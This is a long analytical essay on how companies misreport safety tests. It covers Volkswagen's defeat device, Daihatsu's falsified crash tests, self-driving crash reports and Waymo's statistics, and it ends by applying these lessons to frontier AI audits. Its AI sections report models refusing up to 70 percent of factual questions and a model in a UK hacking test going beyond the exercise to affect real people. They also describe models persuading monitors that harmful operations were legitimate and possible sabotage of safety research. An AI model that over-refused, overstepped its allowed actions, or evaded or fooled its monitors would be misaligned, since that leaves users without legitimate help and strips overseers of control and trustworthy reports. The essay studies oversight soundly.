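Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the university submitted its final report. Oliver Schmidt, who was responsible for the company's compliance with American environmental rules, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." If they were not, he added, everything would stay as it was. Supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. In April a task force gave one of the supervisors a presentation that included the fines Volkswagen might face if regulators found out.

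In October 2014 Volkswagen employees met California's regulator and blamed the cars' high emissions on driving patterns and technical issues. In December the company announced a voluntary recall. When the regulator tested repaired cars the following spring, emissions had fallen somewhat but were still too high. The regulator asked more specific questions, and American regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models.

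On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the regulator that continued to hide the defeat device. The next day an employee ignored his instructions and said that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. On September 3 a supervisor formally admitted that the device existed, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. The EPA made the matter public on September 18 in a notice accusing Volkswagen of breaking the law.

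Volkswagen's September admission covered only the smaller engines, so it was too soon to assume that the company had nothing left to hide. In March 2015 Audi employees had told California's regulator that the larger engine did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved the cars the next day. On November 2, six weeks after the scandal became public, the EPA accused the company of cheating with that engine too. Volkswagen denied it the same day. Audi conceded part of the accusation 17 days later and more of it over the following eight months.

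Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It pleaded guilty to three felonies. One was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents when they expected an order to preserve them. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion. According to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, on the Norwegian news site Digi.no, the company had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide and had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation by July 2026.

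### What the outsiders needed

The laboratory test could not have exposed the fraud, no matter who ran it. Volkswagen's diesels passed about as reliably as clean ones, so a pass was almost no evidence about emissions on the road (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Repeating the test did not help, and the same is true of safety tests when an AI model can tell it is being evaluated.

The university's engineers could run a different test because they had a portable instrument and Volkswagen sold its cars to the public. They did not need the company's permission, data or software. The law also set a limit they could compare their results with. Without that limit, Volkswagen could have argued about whether the emissions were high at all. A result of 35 times the limit is hard to dismiss even if the instrument is off by half.

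They also had little to gain from a bad result. The center had ties to the industry, with companies among its sponsors and many of its graduates working for manufacturers, but these gave it no motive to make Volkswagen look bad. The ICCT had been hoping for clean cars. A finding that disappoints its funder is more credible than one that pleases the funder, for the same reason that a drug trial that favors its sponsor deserves some suspicion.

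These advantages were enough to reveal the gap between laboratory and road results, but Volkswagen spent more than a year explaining it away. Only regulators could block the sale of next year's cars, and the company confessed soon after they threatened to do so. By then, the affected cars had been on sale for about six years.

### Whether Volkswagen was alone

After the scandal, European governments tested diesels from many makers. Meyer and colleagues, who work for the ICCT, later collected 1,559 of these tests, along with tests by independent organizations and measurements from roadside sensors. The cars had been approved under the Euro 5 and Euro 6 emissions standards, before on-road tests became compulsory. The researchers called a result "suspicious" if it was high enough to suggest a prohibited defeat device, and set a different threshold for each kind of test. The table gives the government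 results for the main kinds of test. The certified value is the car's emissions in its official test, and must be at or below the legal limit.

| Government test | Suspicious if above | Euro 5 models with a suspicious result | Euro 6 models with a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test with a tiny change, such as an open window | 1.1 times the certified value | 21 of 44 | 33 of 58 |
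| Larger change, such as colder air or higher speed | 1.5 times the certified value | 118 of 121 | 86 of 91 |
| Started with a warm engine | 0.6 times the certified value | 62 of 63 | 54 of 60 |
| Ordinary driving on the road | 2.1 times the legal limit | 58 of 62 | 53 of 61 |

Between 77 and 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages were suspicious, depending on the source of the data. The lowest figure comes from government tests of Euro 6 cars in controlled conditions, and the highest comes from roadside sensors that measured the exhaust of passing cars. In the sensor data, all 55 Euro 5 engine types and 38 of the 39 Euro 6 types exceeded the threshold.

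A suspicious result is not proof of a defeat device, and the number of suspicious results depends on the thresholds used. With a warm engine, a car could emit 30 percent less than its certified value and still count as suspicious. Meyer and colleagues set this threshold low because a warm engine's emission controls should work properly from the start. But even under the European Commission's looser threshold of 1.5, 67 percent of Euro 5 models and 57 percent of Euro 6 models had a suspicious result. Those cars emitted much more in conditions that should have made them cleaner, which is hard to explain by the ordinary strain of real driving. Some of the government reports concentrated on cars that had already done badly, so the percentages may overstate how common the problem was.

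On the road, Euro 5 diesels emitted an average of 4.1 times their limit and Euro 6 diesels 4.5 times theirs, so excess emissions were normal across the industry. The remaining dispute was whether other makers had cheated or had merely built cars that worked well only in a narrow range of conditions that included the test.

### The carmakers' defense

When governments asked about the results, most makers did not deny them but said they had reduced emission controls to protect the engine. Diesels can limit nitrogen oxides through exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. The soot in that exhaust can clog parts, especially in the cold, so makers turned the system down or off outside a certain temperature range. They cited low temperatures as a reason for high emissions in 48 models.

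This is a real engineering problem, but it does not explain everything. Dutch officials found that in a Suzuki with a Fiat engine, recirculation depended on how long the engine had been on, and Fiat Chrysler could not explain why. The official European test lasted about 20 minutes, so a timer alone could distinguish it from a longer drive. Even where protection was the true reason, the makers had chosen parts that could not withstand ordinary European weather with the controls fully on.

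The European Union's highest court has mostly rejected the defense. In 2020 it ruled that only an immediate risk of damage that makes the car dangerous to drive can justify a defeat device, which excludes gradual clogging and aging. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagen cars whose controls worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C. The court held that temperatures below 15°C are normal in the EU, and that no device can be legal if it operates for most of the year in normal driving. Volkswagen replied that its range began at 10°C, not 15°C, and that recirculation remained fully active below that (Insurance Journal, 2022). Meyer and colleagues applied these rulings to what makers had told governments and counted 66 models with strategies that the law should now prohibit.

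In August 2025 the court rejected another defense, ruling that a carmaker is liable for an unlawful defeat device even if a regulator approved the car (press release, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*). National courts may limit a buyer's compensation to 15 percent of the price if that adequately covers the loss. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Volkswagen expected little effect because few diesel lawsuits were still pending in Germany.

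### The English ruling

An English court has since reached a very different conclusion about similar cars. About 1.6 million people had sued carmakers in England, and the first big trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. In July 2026 the court rejected most of the main allegations, according to its own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). Transport Topics reported in *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* that the court upheld two out of 38.

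The outcome depended largely on the definition of a defeat device. The court held that such a device must sense some feature of the test and must have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test, so a maker could pass honestly and sell a car that polluted several times as much in traffic without breaking any rule. A buyer could therefore learn much less about the car from its certificate than they would assume, even though the certificate was accurate.

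The court did find prohibited devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents claimants. The device in the Mercedes changed the engine coolant's target temperature, and the company had removed it with an update in December 2015. The devices in the other two cars changed the fuel injection. In 2023 Meyer and colleagues wrote that nobody had definitively found another maker using a device like Volkswagen's. Under the English court's strict definition, these three devices come close to Volkswagen's, though the court was not ruling on a criminal conspiracy.

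The judge also considered a wider definition, in case a higher court preferred one. Most of the allegations would still fail under it, but she would find more defeat devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer in the trial. She accepted that a risk of engine damage could justify a device only if the danger was immediate, much as the EU's court had. She thought claimants would usually need test data to show that a setting made the controls less effective, and she found none of the methods for isolating the effect of one setting entirely satisfactory. This is a fair criticism of inferring a defeat device from high emissions alone, which the ICCT's thresholds encourage.

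In October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Mercedes has argued that it owes buyers nothing, even for cars with a prohibited device, because the buyers lost nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

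Few makers besides Volkswagen have been shown to have built software to recognize a test, but nearly all sold diesels whose test results were a poor guide to their emissions on the road. A city trying to predict its air quality from the certificates would have been wrong by a factor of four, whether or not the cars had such software.

### Taking the test out of the laboratory

From September 2017, Europe required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory, using the kind of portable instrument that had exposed Volkswagen. Two years later the rule covered all new cars. Traffic, weather and route vary between drives, so there is no fixed cycle for software to detect. The results are also less precise, so regulators at first let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. That is still less than half of what earlier Euro 6 diesels had averaged.

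Meyer and colleagues say that the new test has helped lower emissions on the road and reduce the use of defeat devices in new cars. Better technology and carmakers' fear of lawsuits arrived at about the same time and may explain some of the improvement. The test excludes steep climbs and hard acceleration beyond certain limits, so a car could in principle pass it and still pollute heavily in those conditions. Regulators check cars in use only until they are five years old or have covered 100,000 kilometers, though many stay on the road much longer.

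Roadside sensors avoid some of these problems, because a car cannot detect that it is passing one. A sensor takes only one reading of each car, possibly at an unusual moment, but the average across many cars of the same type is informative. Meyer and colleagues found that these averages were fairly close to the results of governments' road tests. They recommend using the sensors to decide which cars to investigate.

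The new test did little to reduce emissions from cars already sold. Makers recalled only some of them, usually to change the software, and governments often published no tests of the repaired cars. Fiat Chrysler said one of its updates would reduce emissions to six times the limit, and that it could not reduce them further without large hardware changes.

### Falsified safety tests in Japan

On-road testing works when a product behaves differently in use and outsiders can measure the difference. It would not have exposed Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars owned by Toyota, which falsified the tests themselves. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu admitted that it had modified the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests but not those of the cars it sold. In December an outside committee reported 174 more irregularities, the oldest from 1989, affecting 64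 models, some sold under other brands. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own collision sensors.

Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, which left engineers no time to fail a test and try again. The case it described is closer to Boeing's than to Volkswagen's, since the engineers apparently wanted to avoid delays and did not set out to sell cars they knew would fail.

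Japan's transport ministry then told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha all reported improper tests. Mazda had also used timers to set off airbags. Some of Toyota's tests broke the rules by being too severe. In one, Toyota hit the back of a car with a heavier barrier than the regulations specified. Toyota argued that a car that passed the harder test would also have passed the official one. That is probably true of this test, but if a regulator lets manufacturers decide which departures from the rules are harmless, it is again relying on their judgment.

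Most of the Daihatsu models passed when they were tested again and went back on sale. So a false report can describe a safe product, and Boeing's process approved a dangerous one while largely following the rules. But an outsider who bought a Daihatsu and crash-tested it would probably have seen it pass and learned nothing about the falsified paperwork. Uncovering the falsification took a whistleblower and access to the company's records, and the oldest irregularity had gone undetected for 34 years.

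## Crash reports from makers of self-driving cars

Daihatsu's engineers could falsify crash tests for decades because the tests took place inside the company. A crash on a public road usually leaves evidence that the company doesn't control, such as another driver's account, a damaged car or a police report. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver-assistance systems. Both run on AI, so some makers of AI systems already have to tell a regulator when their products fail.

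### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't exclude one just because the software handed control back at the last moment.

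| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| An airbag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
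| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not yet confirmed the facts. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential, and only these: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

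Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report a serious crash within one day, report trivial scrapes too, and file every month even if they had no crashes. A company that wrongly filed "no crashes" had made a false statement. Dropping the monthly requirement saved paperwork, but now an outsider can't tell a month without crashes from a month in which the company failed to report one.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order as it is. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years and said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year. Some commenters wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would delay the reports, and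 said it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

The reports contain errors. NHTSA says on its data page that companies have labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

### The dragging that Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

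Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The company's one-day report, filed that afternoon, and a second report on October 11 also left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on November 3.

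Cruise sent NHTSA the full video before filing its first report, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency's 2024 settlement with the company. The written report omitted the worst part of what the video showed, much as the Vioxx article omitted the three heart attacks that Merck disclosed to the FDA. NHTSA said it "discovered" the omission by watching the video, which it had requested (SFist, 2024). The order itself requires only a written report.

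Cruise reported this crash within a day, so a count of crashes would have been right all along. But its description of the crash was misleading, and descriptions are much harder to check than counts. Cruise later reviewed its other reports and added necessary details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had provided a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if it kept to the terms. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise more than these penalties did. California revoked its license, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Newsday). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger,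 2026) counts the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a self-driving program.

### Comparing a company with the national average

Even complete crash reports don't show whether a system is safe, because the number of crashes depends on how much the cars drive. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell. Judging safety from a rate also requires a comparison group, which companies usually choose themselves.

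Tesla has compared the crash rate of cars using its Level 2 software with an average for all driving in the United States. An invented example shows how far such a comparison can go wrong. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets, and drive 30 percent of their miles on highways. The national average, in crashes per million miles, is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1

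Now suppose a company sells software that has no effect on safety, and its customers do 90 percent of their driving with it on highways. Their rate is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

The software seems to prevent 58 percent of crashes, and two more differences can make it look even better. The company's customers may be safer drivers than average, with 20 percent fewer crashes on any road. The company may also count only crashes in which an airbag deployed, which might be half of the crashes in the national figure.

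| Differences from the national average | Crashes per million miles | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| More highway driving | 1.30 | 58% |
| The same, with safer drivers | 1.04 | 66% |
| The same, counting only half the crashes | 0.52 | 83% |

Tesla could accurately report every mile and every crash it counts, and still claim an 83 percent reduction for software that prevents no crashes. A comparison with the national average therefore can't show how well the software works, even if the software is useful. Comparing the same cars on the same roads with the software on and off would be better, though drivers may turn it on mostly when driving is easy. With any Level 2 system, the human driver also prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

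A bad comparison can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are. When two cars collide, national statistics may count one crash or two crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so if its rate were compared with the first figure, a fleet that was as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous. Waymo is right about this, though it has an obvious interest in pointing it out.

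### Waymo's record

Cars from Waymo, which started as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo needs a police report to count a crash as causing serious injury or death, so a few cases may be missing, but three more would still leave a reduction of about 90 percent.

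Waymo deals with two of the problems in the example fairly well. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters a great deal, because the resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It also tries to count the same kinds of crash on both sides. People don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the reduction would be:

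1 − 0.67/2.56 = 0.74, or 74 percent

The mix of drivers is a harder problem. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars are fairly new. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that public data on taxis and sober drivers are too limited for a similar comparison. Its comparison is reasonable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but a city that expects them to replace professional taxi drivers would need a different one.

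Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers. One, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections (Waymo). Peer reviewers can criticize a method, but they don't normally check whether a company has reported every crash. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage and a list of the federal reports behind its figures, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

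### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 and includes about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo. The institute has some connection to the company, since Waymo's page quotes its chief research officer praising Waymo's openness under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

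The institute's researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads, occurred while a human was driving or had incomplete descriptions, which left 736. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would probably have reported 159 of these crashes to the police, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

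Waymo's crash rate by that count was 68 percent below that of human drivers. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about two of every three crashes that belonged in the count for Waymo's true rate to match the human one. The table compares their results with Waymo's own.

| | Waymo: crashes with injuries, through June 2026 | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to the police, 2021–2024 |
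|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

For injury crashes alone, the institute found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's. The Austin result comes from a small sample. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain, because the two analyses cover different years, count different crashes and use different comparison groups. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes, while the institute used an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but it makes its cars look better, and the published figures do not show how much of the gap it explains.

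The institute's analysis was independent, but it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies, which could leave things out, as Cruise's did. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had had about 180 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,020 if humans had been driving. If Waymo's cars were no safer than average, and the human estimate is about right, the company would have had to hide more than 800 injury crashes. Police, hospitals or other drivers would also have known about many of these. An unsafe company would find it very hard to produce this record, so the likelihood ratio is high. The figures also come from ordinary trips, so the software could not have performed well only during a test, as Volkswagen's did. Frontier AI has few failures that outsiders can count this easily.

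### Missing mileage and failures without a crash

The institute could not do the same for any other company. It counted 50 crashes worth reporting to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but neither had published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. Companies with poor rates have the least reason to volunteer their mileage, so Waymo's results may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Crash reports alone can't correct this selective reporting by whole companies.

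NHTSA could require every company to report mileage. It made Cruise report mileage by zip code as part of a 2024 settlement, and it can ask for mileage in any investigation. But in May 2026 it declined to add mileage to the general order, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of self-driving cars. Teoh and colleagues add that having people read every crash description will become unsustainable.

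A few similar crashes can be enough to find a defect. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). Investigators can examine why openpilot might fail to stop for a stationary car without knowing the software's total mileage.

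Crash reports miss failures that don't cause a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, its company would have no crash to report, even if the patient reached the hospital too late.

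## Where the same failures appear in frontier AI

Nobody can yet say how often AI developers' safety reports are wrong, because most describe internal tests and no regulator holds a fuller record to compare them with. The evidence so far comes from single cases, a few reviews by outsiders with unusual access, and experiments on the models. It includes examples of all three problems found in the older industries, though some are much better documented than others.

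### Picking the best of 27 scores

The clearest case of selective reporting concerns models' performance rather than their safety. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

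This practice raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 27 identical models each deserve a score of 1,300, and that luck shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of 27 such scores is about two standard deviations too high:

1,300 + 2 × 10 = 1,320

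To check that luck matters in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received scores 17 points apart.

Meta's versions were not identical, so some of its gain may have been real. LMArena, the organization that ran the site, pointed out in reply that trying several designs and keeping the best is ordinary product development. It also said that models keep collecting votes after release, which should gradually correct a score that was initially too high by luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete with Meta's. But Meta did not release the high-scoring version of Llama 4 to the public, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized that version to appeal to voters. Daihatsu had similarly modified the door linings of cars in crash tests, although Meta labeled its version experimental.

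A developer could likewise run a safety test on several versions of a model, or with several sets of instructions, and report the most reassuring result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not show that any company has done this. The researchers could count Meta's private versions only because an outside organization ran the tests and kept records, whereas developers run most safety tests themselves.

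### When outsiders see more than the public

Researchers do not seem to have compared developers' safety results with outsiders' results on a large scale, as Turner and colleagues did with journal articles and the FDA's files. On a smaller scale, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in 2025 and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with harmful requests more readily than it had expected. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid giving wrong answers.

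Rivals have good reason to look for each other's weaknesses, so this exercise is a little like the rare drug trials that two competing companies pay for together. But neither company tried to reproduce the other's published results, so we cannot learn from the exercise whether either reported its own tests accurately.

Government testers have also found behavior that matters for a developer's claims. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. The figure does not apply to ordinary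 customers' use of Claude, because the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking that it puts on generally released models.

The closest thing to the FDA's files is the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, whose review of the report came out in October, could read passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, including examples of worrying behavior by earlier models and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, they thought that the monitoring was weaker, and that two of the ways models could sabotage safety research were riskier, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items.

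The public version gave a more favorable picture than the full record, as the published antidepressant trials did. Anthropic may have had good reason for this, since describing what slips past a monitor could help someone evade it, but readers of the public version were misled just as much. This is only one report, and the reviewers compared impressions instead of counting results. Anthropic did leave in some embarrassing material. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists several examples, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

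### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's report concluded that, as of July 15, 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they were right, the report is weak evidence of low risk, even though its conclusion is probably true.

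The report claimed that models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do something harmful without the company noticing. Anthropic supported this claim partly with a set of tests. The reviewers thought the tests were a poor substitute for measuring whether a model could evade the company's actual monitoring, because they left out some ways of evading it, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful operation was legitimate. Models later used tactics of this kind in real incidents, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article on METR's work with Anthropic. Some incidents also fit a type of hidden misalignment that the report had argued was unlikely.

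The reviewers recommended that someone attack the monitoring system from end to end to look for gaps. They also wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI systems might undermine the company's own decisions about safety.

A safety case that depends on limited ability gets weaker with each new model. It also requires someone to know what the model cannot do. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, but it had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. These tests concerned research, not concealment, but they suggest that it is getting harder to establish that a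 model is not capable enough.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in several reviews over the past year, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. We can't tell from these agreements alone whether METR is an honest reviewer or one that always agrees, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed each time if the risk really was low. METR's criticisms are more informative, because a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would have had no need to say that the company's evidence was inadequate.

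The reviews have also led to changes. METR criticized the February 2026 report on automated research, then published an updated review that anticipated revisions to Anthropic's public text. Reviews are meant to prompt such revisions, but the revisions can make the final report look better supported than the decision was at the time. METR published both versions of its review with a list of the differences.

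### Assessors with a desk inside the company

The October review relied only on Anthropic's own report, and METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The embedded assessors have since started work and should be able to see much more. Like Boeing's authorized representatives, they work among the people whose decisions they examine, but their position differs in several ways.

| | Boeing's representatives | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
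|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs them? | Boeing | METR | Four outside organizations |
| What do they examine? | Whether a design meets particular requirements | The company's risks, incidents and safeguards | Topics within an agreed scope |
| Can they publish? | No | Yes, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Yes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Can they withhold approval? | Yes, for the requirements delegated to them | No | OpenAI has announced no such power |

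Assessors who can publish are better placed to get a warning out than the Boeing representatives who knew of problems with MCAS, but no regulator has to act on that warning. A Boeing representative could at least refuse to find that a part met the rules, whereas an AI company can release a model despite its assessors' criticism.

春夏冬's article explains that Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest, the company decides what to show them for a narrow study and must approve publication. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. METR's six-person team has the highest level of access. It can publish on the same terms as evaluators at the middle level, use internal tools and systems much as Anthropic's own risk team does, and watch models being trained. Anthropic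 withholds customers' data, legally privileged communications and, in most cases, the internal design of its models, which it considers easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it has the final say on whether a passage belongs to a category it may redact. METR can tell readers how much access it had, a right that became important within weeks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

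Readers know from the statement about redactions that the evidence exists, which is more than a doctor could learn about an unpublished drug trial, but readers cannot examine it. METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about what it meant. Readers have to accept METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

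Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has given METR.

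The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and no law requires it to let the team stay, so METR may worry that it would lose its access if it wrote a very damaging report. The personal ties are also a problem, though few people understand frontier models well without having worked near the companies that build them. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and the two can be hard to find in the same person, as the FAA learned with Boeing's engineers.

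Outsiders from this small community have nevertheless found things the companies had missed. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which people spent three weeks trying to get past a company's monitoring of its own AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that October. Both turned up new vulnerabilities. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. So heavy redaction is not inevitable, although it may become more common as evaluators see more sensitive material.

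Access may also be less useful if nobody can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). If METR's team misjudges something it saw on an internal system, another group would need similar access to find the mistake.

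### How much an audit can rule out

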